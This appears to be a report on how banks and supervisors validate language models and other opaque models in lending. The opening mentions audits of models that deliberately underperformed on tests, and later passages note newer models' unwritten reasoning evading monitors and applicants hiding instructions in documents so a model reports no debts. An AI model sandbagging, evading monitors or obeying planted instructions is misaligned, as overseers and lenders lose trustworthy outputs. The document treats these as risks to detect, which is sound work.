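Other audits are more favourable to white-box access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI investigators examine the model from the 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than those with other tools, and could do so without the training data, although this result covers one model. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite audits by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

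Based on these audits, a bank could use white-box tools to identify possible biases that nobody had thought to test for. For example, if a description or feature refers to a borrower's religion, the bank can test for religious bias with matched pairs. An unsuccessful search does not show that the model is unbiased, since even the best tool in *AuditBench* missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts.

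### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

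Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems where it could measure progress.

Lindsey also gives a reason why white-box tools are increasingly needed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A bank should therefore not assume that the newest models still write out their multi-step reasoning.

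The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents may work. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. A bank that relied on such a monitor would have to validate it like any other grader.

### Letters the model has not yet seen

The tools differ in how much they can show about a model's treatment of an attribute in letters that borrowers have not yet written.

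| Tool | What it can support about new letters |
|---|---|
| Probe | How reliably it will detect the attribute in letters like those in its test, but not what the model does with it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which attributes might be worth testing |
| Attribution graph | A hypothesis from one letter, to test on others |
| Steering | The effect of a change in the activations, for letters like those in the test |
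| Activation-to-text tool | Possible attributes to test, and a fallible description of each new letter as it arrives |

None of these tools shows whether an effect is positive or negative for every letter, as a scorecard coefficient does for every applicant. Editing activations comes closest, because an edit along a single direction gives every possible letter the same value along that direction at that point in the model. The bank can establish this from the formula, without tests.

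The guarantee covers only the direction, not the attribute itself. A model may also store race in combinations of activations that the direction misses, much as an address can act as a proxy for race in a scorecard with no race field. Measuring how much of the effect is left requires matched-pair tests on the edited model, and the results apply only to the kinds of letter in the sample.

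## What do financial supervisors accept when a model cannot be explained?

Even after running matched pairs and trying every interpretability tool, a validator cannot show how a language model will treat every future customer letter, so supervisors must decide what weaker evidence to accept. They have been wary of opaque models since at least 2001, when international regulators were planning to let banks calculate capital with their own credit models. That year, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote that a "black box" which bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in its estimates of default, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recount. No major supervisor has since set a numerical standard for how well a bank must understand a model.

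### The American guidance before and after April 2026

The main US supervisory guidance for 15 years was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. Under it, validation was expected to include ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and an evaluation of conceptual soundness. To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator reviewed the evidence for the developer's methods and choice of variables, and checked that they agreed with published research and sound industry practice. A validator can do this for a scorecard one variable at a time, but the developer of a language model never chose "missed payments" as a variable, so there is no such choice to review.

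SR 11-7 made an allowance for models bought from vendors. A bank without full information about such a model might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and recording how the output changes) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one).

SR 26-2, the guidance that replaced it in April 2026, extends a similar allowance to any model it covers. When reviewing the theory is less practical, a validator may use interpretability measures or benchmarking. The Federal Reserve and the two other agencies do not define either kind of evidence or say how much is enough.

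Benchmarking is useful, but it can miss errors that both models share. Suppose a bank runs a new model and its old scorecard on the same 10,000 applicants and has staff examine the cases where the two results differ most. This will expose many errors that only one of the two makes. But if both were fitted to the records of borrowers the bank accepted, both may misjudge the risk of applicants it turned down in the same way, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

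The allowance does not extend to generative models, because SR 26-2 excludes them along with "agentic" AI, which can take actions by itself. The guidance covers a neural network that scores applicants from a dozen named inputs, but not a language model that reads their letters. The agencies have relaxed the demand for theory for models whose developers can often still guarantee the direction of an input's effect. They have offered nothing specific for generative models, where theory helps least.

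The boundary is harder to draw when a bank combines a language model with a scorecard. If the language model reads the number of missed payments from a letter and passes it to the scorecard, the guidance covers only the scorecard. But the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk. On the scorecard described earlier, reading one missed payment as two multiplies an applicant's predicted odds of default by 2.2, so the scorecard's validator has good reason to measure how often the language model misreads the letters.

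The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a move towards more flexible, principles-based guidance with a narrower definition of a model. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a rule the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this changes less than it seems. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. For example, a bank that skips a validation step could face action if its use of the model then breaches fair lending law.

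The same reasoning applies to the models the agencies left out. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to face the risks of generative AI even without definitive guidance. According to the consultancy Protiviti, the agencies committed to issuing a request for information on AI models, usually an early step towards new guidance. It is unclear whether they have published it.

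### What US examiners may ask about

Examiners have begun asking banks about AI without waiting for guidance. By June 2026 these questions were part of routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, six people familiar with the matter said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

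State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners may use for AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that some state attorneys general want to go further and are pressing Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

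The most detailed federal document is the framework the OCC issued to its examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers "Super Intelligence", the current administration's name for AI, and mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework therefore uses cautious wording, describing what a bank "may" do or "could" consider. Banks still have a reason to read it, because their examiners will. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises clients that it gives an insight into what examiners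 may consider.

The OCC suggests rating each use of AI by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Explainability is still a relevant factor, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are.

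The OCC says some established principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for generative systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the potential consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, how random its output is, and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. Because the degree of independence can vary, a drafting aid might need only a check by the team that built it.

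The parts on testing and monitoring follow the same logic. How broad, rigorous, frequent and independent the testing should be may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The rare events are harder to monitor because random samples seldom catch them.

The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical means to step in. The OCC suggests choosing between them partly by volume. For example, if a bank receives 10,000 letters a day and carefully checking each summary against its letter takes three minutes, approving every summary takes 500 hours of work a day, or about 70 full-time staff. A reviewer who reads only the summary could work much faster but would miss anything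 the model had left out.

Recent federal guidance stopped short of regulating banks' use of AI, but Patrick Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can apply tools they already have. His view fits the OCC's framework, under which AI adds to existing credit, compliance and operational risks and examiners are not to treat it as a separate category.

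### Other countries' rules

Most other supervisors also rely on general rules about models or AI, at different stages of completion.

| Place | Main rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | SS1/23 on model risk | In force since May 2024 |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 on model risk | Final version September 2025, due to take effect in May 2027 |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Put out for consultation in November 2025 |
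| European Union | Law on banks' capital models | In force |
| European Union | AI Act rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring | Postponed to December 2027 |

The UK's PRA defines explainability as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. In SS1/23, it lists a lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex, and complexity raises the model's risk rating. Firms at a UK roundtable called the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings untenable for AI, according to a summary published in February 2026. They have an interest in saying so, since examining those workings is expensive and often produces an unfavourable result for the model. The research still supports them on language models, but much less on credit models with named inputs, whose inner workings a developer can keep readable without giving up much.

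Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), was stricter in its 2023 draft of guideline E-23. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model, and it wanted how the model reached an outcome to be explainable. They note that, read strictly, this requirement would be hard for deep neural networks to meet. The final guideline explicitly covers machine learning and applies to insurers as well as banks.

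The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed rules specifically for AI, including generative models and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would face stricter controls, including those on explanation. MAS had earlier reviewed how banks manage these systems, and in 2024 it noted a general lack of established methods for explaining generative models' output or judging its fairness. A firm in Singapore therefore cannot comply by simply adopting a recognised method.

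In the European Union, the strictest demands apply to models used to calculate capital. The law requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but the Dutch central bank and markets regulator have pointed out that a model can estimate credit risk better than a traditional one and still produce results that are not intuitive. Even under this requirement, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

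The AI Act has different requirements. Once its postponed rules apply, a high-risk system will have to be transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also be suitably accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it, but none of these duties requires anyone to read the weights.

Supervisors in Japan and the United Arab Emirates differ widely on bought models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a firm may have to validate a vendor's model on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates states that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The Emirati standard dates from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Taken literally, the standard would rule out every large language model on the market for any use that counts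 as modelling, because even the vendors do not fully understand these models.

Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability in more depth where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees or auditors. It wanted to know what drove an application's results or how the application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. Behavioural tests provide the second kind of evidence, so a bank can produce it for a vendor's language model too.

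### Matching the explanation to the risk

*Managing explanations*, written by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, contains the fullest set of proposals for updating rules on model risk. The institute helps supervisors around the world apply international standards, but the proposals are the authors' own and not BIS policy.

Supervisors would have firms set an acceptable standard of explanation for each use of a model. The standard would be higher where a wrong output could cost a lot of money or where a customer or regulator is likely to ask for reasons. An internal search tool would need little explanation. A model that decides on loans would need to be inherently explainable or come with several explanation methods, since one method may not serve a validator and a customer equally well. Firms would record in their validation reports how they had dealt with explainability.

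Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that risk ratings already require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This is partly because opacity counts twice in a scheme like the PRA's: it raises a model's rating, and the higher rating then requires a better explanation. The OCC's approach reduces this problem by considering consequences first, so an opaque model can stay in a low tier if its use is harmless.

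When a model's decisions have serious consequences, requiring an explanation may be useful. A bank that cannot explain a lending model as required has a reason to choose a simpler model or limit how it uses the opaque one. International guidance for insurance supervisors suggests that where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak, insurers could consider a simpler model or use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. For example, an insurer might keep its usual pricing formula and use a neural network to find groups of policies that the formula seems to underprice. Its actuaries could then decide whether to change the formula, which would remain readable.

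The guidance also allows for systems that cannot be explained to the desired level. Insurers should then adopt and document other measures, such as tighter data management and human oversight. So even formal requirements for explanation usually allow exceptions, and the dispute is over how broad those exceptions should be.

### Waivers for models that perform better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first have developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs than its challengers across scenarios with substantially different inputs. The inputs need to vary because a small gain on last year's applicants could disappear when economic conditions change.

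Their bolder proposal is a waiver. Supervisors could allow a complex model that does not fully meet the standard of explanation if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They reason that banning such models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving customers better. The waiver would apply only when the gap in explanation is limited, and supervisors would also consider how risky the use is. The gap might well be too large for a large language model, so the proposal seems to suit boosted trees or small neural networks better than a chatbot.

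A firm with a waiver would also need safeguards. One is frequent testing, sometimes by outsiders, to check that the output stays consistent under varying conditions. These tests catch a model that gives the same customer different answers on different days, but a model that always writes a colder summary for borrowers with foreign names would pass because its unfairness is consistent.

Another safeguard is a circuit breaker, which automatically halts the model in extreme or unexpected situations. Suppose staff reread 200 summaries a day, about 1% of summaries are normally bad, and the software stops the model when staff find seven or more bad ones in a day. At the normal failure rate, the breaker will trip by chance about once in 230 days. If the failure rate jumps to 5%, the breaker has an 88% chance of tripping on the first day. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the breaker will take about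 nine days on average to trip, and by then the model will have handled many more letters. A breaker therefore protects well against sudden breakdowns but poorly against small or selective ones. It also works only if staff recognise bad summaries.

For uses with a large potential impact, banks would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly once they find a serious flaw, which requires another way to do the work. A bank that has dismissed the people who used to read the letters cannot switch the model off for long, even if its policy requires it.

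Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that existing rules often require a new review when a model changes, but that it is unclear what counts as a change in AI. Their proposals do not settle this. A change to a scorecard is a new coefficient or input, while a change to a generative model could be a vendor's update, a new document in the search system or one extra sentence in the system prompt. A bank could never finish a full review if each of these changes triggered a new one, but if none did, a waiver could cover a very different system within months.

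### Limits on what an opaque model can do to capital

Capital rules offer protection that does not depend on explaining the model. An output floor limits how low a bank's own models can set its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the floor is 72.5% of the amount given by the regulators' standard formulas. If those formulas give €100 million and the bank's model gives €50 million, the requirement is €72.5 million.

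Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow well-performing complex models for capital if they apply a stricter floor or confine such models to certain types of risk and exposure. With a floor of 85%, the bank in the example would have to count €85 million. The model could then save the bank at most €15 million, so the supervisor would not need to know why the model's figure was so low. However, the bank would also benefit much less from a model that was right. The floor limits only how far the model can reduce the bank's capital, and does not protect applicants if the bank uses the same model to refuse loans.

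Limits make sense here because outcomes accumulate slowly. Suppose a bank has 500 loans to large companies, and one model puts the yearly chance of default at 0.2% while another puts it at 0.1%. If defaults are independent, the bank will see a year without any default 37% of the time if the first model is right and 61% of the time if the second is. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence for the lower figure, although choosing it could considerably reduce the capital the bank must hold. More years help, but company defaults cluster in recessions, so ten calm years may provide little more evidence than one. For a portfolio like this, a validator could show hardly any model to be "unambiguously" better within a career.

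### Whether performance can make up for a missing explanation

The best-known case against waivers is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin objects to deploying an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards. She argues that a firm could use the explanation in place of the model if the two always agreed, and that otherwise the explanation is wrong about some people, who cannot be identified in advance.

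Rudin also denies that firms usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. For example, on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, a rule of a few lines using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that courts had been using. More generally, Rudin argues that when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, as often happens, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

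Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, noted in 2023 that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Koklev's tests on credit data support this. On the largest datasets, requiring boosted trees' predictions to move in the expected directions as inputs changed barely reduced accuracy. A lender will probably struggle to show that it needs a waiver for a model with a dozen named inputs.

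Those who would rely on testing instead can draw on medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without agreement on how it works. They were right to rely on trials, because plausible theories of how a treatment works have often turned out to be false. By this reasoning, a validator who demands an explanation of how a model works may get one that is satisfying but wrong, when careful testing would have revealed more.

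The comparison is fair, but drugs are easier to judge by outcomes than models are. A lithium tablet will have the same composition next year, while a vendor may replace a language model twice in that time. A drug company must also run controlled trials, with outcomes agreed in advance, before it sells a drug. A bank that wanted to govern its models purely by outcomes would need similar discipline, which is more than any of the supervisors discussed here now requires.

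Both camps start by comparing the opaque model with a simpler one. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want developers to justify a complex model against simpler challengers. They disagree when the opaque model clearly performs better, as it usually will with free text, because a scorecard cannot process a letter. Rudin's argument about accuracy was mainly about other kinds of data. A bank can still follow Rudin's advice for the lending decision by using a language model only to extract information from the text and a scorecard to decide whether to lend.

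Good performance can better substitute for an explanation when the bank can see the outcomes of the model's decisions. If a model sorts letters, staff notice most errors within days and can correct them, so a good record is strong evidence that the model works. But if it decides who gets a loan, the bank must wait to learn whether accepted borrowers repay, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A model that rejects good customers could therefore keep an excellent record. A lender can fill this gap by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it approved 1,000 of them, 20% defaulted and each default cost $5,000, the evidence would cost the lender $1 million.

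## How do firms validate generative models they cannot inspect?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms every two years on how they use AI. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used and 34% said they understood it completely, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October.

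According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, though the regulators caution that the survey's respondents and scope have changed. Firms therefore rely more on suppliers for systems where an error would matter more, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside systems.

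Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A firm that does not monitor a supplier's model may not notice if the model changes after validation.

Few firms let these systems act alone. At most 9% used AI agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task, such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Most used agents to support decisions, so a validator usually has to judge text or figures that a person will read before deciding.

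### Banks that skip validation

When banks gave their staff Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models, most classed it as a productivity tool, so they did not have to validate it. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, the head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which firms build many applications. Risk.net also surveyed 13 banks for a feature summarised on its *Risk Management* page. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, while the rest, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the risk.

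Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before use. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional way. Validation is meant to find their weaknesses, especially invented output, so that the bank can add other controls such as human review and a library of approved prompts. Sharma bases this advice on tests but withheld the results for confidentiality, so other banks cannot check them.

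No set of tests could cover everything employees might ask Copilot, but a bank can test the things they ask for most. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) proposes separate tests for each use, such as summarising email threads or answering questions about documents, using material from the business to expose subtle errors.

Banks also have a financial reason not to classify a tool as a model. At a roundtable held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies said that validating AI output takes a lot of resources, and they discussed the incentive to declassify tools to reduce the burden. Worsley and Barlow (2025), in *Getting the GenAI balance right*, propose matching the depth of validation to the risk of the use, as the OCC does. By that standard, Copilot needs little validation for tidying up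 emails and much more for summarising a credit file.

### Validating one use of a model

Risk.net's *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out that model risk management has long assumed that a model gives a stable, repeatable output for a given input. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has studied how banks can adapt when that assumption fails. Iason's *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026) summarizes the institute's conclusion that banks need to extend their existing rules, not replace them. The main extension is to treat the whole workflow as the source of risk.

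A workflow includes the model, the prompt, the documents a search system retrieves, the filters that block some outputs, and the person who reviews the result. The validator now asks whether this version of the model, with this prompt and these documents, produces drafts good enough for this purpose, instead of whether the model is sound in general. The bank therefore has to record every prompt and review changes to it, as it would for a scorecard's coefficients.

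Firms need to test the whole workflow as well as its parts, because errors in the parts add up. Suppose the search system finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model answers correctly 98% of the time when it has that passage. If a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, the workflow is right only about 93% of the time. Testing the parts separately is still useful for identifying which one to repair.

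An end-to-end test also needs a realistic copy of the workflow. To test an internal chatbot at the Singaporean bank UOB, an outside tester needed a mock-up that closely matched the live system, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025).

One of the Turing Institute's case studies describes a system that drafts sections of credit applications for large corporate loans, using documents that staff upload. Its use is clearly limited, and a person checks the drafts. The case studies also include tests for invented statements and for whether the source documents support the text, and a second language model grades outputs every day to catch changes. Iason describes the drafting system as a low-impact use. That rating depends heavily on the reviewer catching errors, because a missed one could affect a large loan.

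Validating every use separately is slow when a bank has hundreds. Some banks therefore validate shared components once and review low-risk tools in groups. This saves work, but a group review can easily miss a fault in one tool's prompt.

### Fewer false alarms in sanctions screening

Banks check customers and payments against lists of sanctioned people and companies. Their software raises an alert when a name resembles one on a list, and staff must clear many false alarms. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, describes how a validator assessed a language model that reduces these alerts.

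The paper proposes three measures that don't require access to the weights: how much the model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt, how stable they are, and how well they agree with human judgement. It concludes that the model improved precision (the share of alerts that are genuine) and made decisions easier to audit.

Sanctions screening suits this kind of validation because the validator can compare the model's answers with staff decisions on many past alerts. But precision can rise even when the model makes a serious mistake. Suppose 20 of 10,000 alerts are genuine, a precision of 0.2%. If the model closes 8,000 alerts and all are false alarms, precision rises to 1%. If two of the 8,000 are genuine, precision still rises to 0.9%, but the bank may pay two people under sanctions.

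The validator must therefore also measure how often the model closes a genuine alert. If it closes none of the 20, the upper bound on that rate is still about 14%. Adding 300 realistic genuine matches to the test lowers the bound to about 1% if the model keeps them all open.

### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors update foundation models often, sometimes without a detailed list of changes. A bank can usually ask for a version that will not change, but the vendor may withdraw it at short notice. If the vendor gives 60 days' notice and the bank needs 90 days to validate the replacement, the bank must either use an unvalidated version for 30 days or stop using the model for that time.

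Iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026) summarises *Move Fast Without Breaking the Bank*, a paper from the Turing Institute and others. It recommends both advance notice of material changes and contracts that require vendors to document a model's intended use, limits and test results. It also treats a new prompt, filter or set of source documents as a change to the model.

After an update, the validator should compare the old and new versions' results on each test file. Suppose each version is wrong on 20 of 500 files. If both fail on the same 20, little has changed. If the new version fails on a different 20, the error rate is the same, but reviewers who have learned where the old version fails will look for errors in the wrong places.

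Banks can catch unannounced changes to a model by running the same set of files through it every week. If an update spoils the model's output on 1% of files, a set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected files. The check would then miss the problem every week, so the bank should replace some of the files regularly.

### Would access to the weights help?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than a model's outputs. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss rare failures. The auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it.

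An auditor who has access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the output most strongly towards a failure, instead of searching for them by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. The vendor does not have to hand over a copy of the weights, because the auditor can run these tests on the vendor's computers.

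*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to test a model's outputs, though it does not consider this level of access ideal. Such tests work on any kind of model, and their results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

A bank would gain less from the weights than a specialist auditor would. No verifier can prove how a large language model treats every letter, and in the *AuditBench* experiments the three most successful tools used only outputs. Most banks also lack staff who could use the other tools well. The best argument for access is that a bank could use the weights to search for rare failures, then test whatever it found on its own letters.

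For many banks, the greatest benefit of holding the weights may be that nobody else can change them. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when to update it, but as Iason notes, the bank must also secure the model, monitor it and provide enough computing power.

Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. A bank could use much of this without experts in neural networks. For example, if the vendor's tests show that the model often misreads tables, the validator can include more tables in the bank's own test.

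Banks could also share the cost of deeper checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI systems. The lowest is an audit of a few weeks through the vendor's ordinary interface, and the third is several years of oversight with full access to the model. A single audit could serve every bank that buys the model, although each bank would still have to test its own prompts and documents. Progress may be slow, because AI companies are becoming less open as they compete, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

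### Extract, check, then score

A validator also has less to prove about a language model if the firm uses it only to extract facts and leaves the decision to a scorecard. The model fills in named fields, such as annual revenue and missed payments, and a person or a fixed rule checks them before they reach the scorecard. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) lists such extraction among the main opportunities for generative AI and invented output among the main risks. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told ministers that the PRA was also exploring language models for tasks such as data extraction.

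The validator can now check each field against a correct answer, but small error rates add up across a file. If the model gets each of 12 fields right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 11% of files will contain at least one error. Checks that catch nine out of ten errors reduce this to about 1.2%.

Software can easily check for some errors. If the model must quote the passage behind each value, the software can confirm that the passage exists, which catches most invented figures. It can also check whether the accounts add up and whether the stated revenue roughly matches the deposits on the bank statements.

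Other errors are harder to catch:

- **Wrong meaning.** The accounts may list a debt as "250" in a table headed "thousands of pounds". The quotation is genuine, but the debt is £250,000.
- **Omission.** If the model overlooks a second loan on page 31, there is no quotation to check.
- **Judgement.** A field such as "revenue excluding one-off sales" depends on what counts as one-off, and two accountants may disagree.
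- **Manipulation.** Applicants supply the documents, so a dishonest one could hide text in them that instructs the model to report no debts.
- **Uneven accuracy.** The model may misread unfamiliar names or layouts more often, which would put some groups of applicants at a disadvantage even though the scorecard treats every value alike.

The scorecard's guarantee therefore covers only the fields the model records, not the file itself. If an owner writes a persuasive letter about three missed payments and the model records none of them, the applicant scores better than one who plainly reported a single missed payment.

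The bank also loses any information the fields leave out. A letter might explain that the borrower missed payments during a flood, but a scorecard has no input for floods. A loan officer can take this into account, but an officer who relies on the model's summary of the letter is again depending on free text.

### Human review and fallbacks

Sharma calls human review the most important single control against invented output. But executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that it matters more for firms to keep overall accountability than to have human review (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

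A reviewer's value depends on how many errors they catch, which a bank can measure. The Turing Institute warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and of the gradual loss of the skills needed to check it. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error, a reviewer may approve dozens of good drafts before seeing a bad one. The bank can plant errors in some drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and correct the drafts before anyone uses them. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Banks at Oliver Wyman's roundtable said they wanted to monitor the performance of the model and the human together.

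Page references help reviewers because they make claims quick to check. It helps more if the officer notes the main risks before reading the draft, so that the draft cannot influence those notes, but this uses up much of the time the draft saves.

A fallback is whatever the bank uses when it has to switch the model off, such as an older model, another vendor's model or staff who do the work by hand. Suppose a bank receives 120 loan files a week, and an officer needs half an hour per file with the model's draft and two hours without it. With the model, officers spend 60 hours a week on these files. Without it, they could finish only 30 files in the same time, so the bank needs a rule for which files come first, or extra staff it can call on.

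If the first vendor's model fails, a second vendor's model keeps the work going at the same speed, but the bank has to validate it in advance with its own prompt. Both models may also fail at the same time if they depend on the same supplier. The three largest suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported, according to DIGIT.

### A small-business loan file

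Suppose the same bank handles about 6,000 small-business applications a year and wants a language model to read each file and draft a one-page risk summary. Each file contains two years of accounts, a year of bank statements and a letter from the owner. The model first extracts 12 fields with page references. Software checks them and a scorecard calculates the chance of default. The model then drafts the summary, and a loan officer reads it alongside the score and the file before deciding.

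The validator breaks "the system works" into separate claims and tests each one. The results below are invented but realistic in size.

| Claim | Evidence | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The fields are correct | After the software checks, 20 of 500 past files had a wrong field, so the true share is probably 2.6% to 6.1% | Accuracy on rare files, such as the six with handwritten accounts |
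| A missed payment never improves the score | The sign of the scorecard's coefficient, which covers every applicant | That the model recorded the right number of missed payments |
| Drafts contain no seriously false statements | Credit staff compared 300 drafts with the files and found none | A failure rate below 1%, so there could be up to 60 bad drafts a year |
| Drafts mention every serious problem | The model mentioned 188 of 200 problems planted in copies of real files | Problems of a kind that nobody planted |
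| The owner's name does not affect the draft | In 1,000 pairs that differed only in the name, a second model judged the draft with the foreign name more negative 520 times | Small effects, other signs of origin and biases that the grader shares |
| Officers catch the errors | They found 70 of 100 planted errors | Whether they catch the model's own errors, and whether they stay alert |
| The live system is the one tested | The bank records the version and prompt, and reruns 200 files weekly | Changes that affect none of those files |
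| The bank can manage without the model | Officers read files by hand for two days each quarter | How they would cope with an outage of several weeks |

Whether it is acceptable for a model to get fields wrong in 4% of files depends on what the model replaces. If staff who type in the fields by hand make errors in 5% of files, the model is no worse on average. The validator should still check whether the model's errors are larger or fall more heavily on certain applicants.

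The result on names is reassuring but not conclusive. A split of 520 to 480 could easily arise by chance, but it is also consistent with the model writing the more negative draft for the foreign name in up to 55% of pairs. The bank could test more pairs. It could also remove names before giving the file to the model and restore them afterwards, though other signs of origin would remain.

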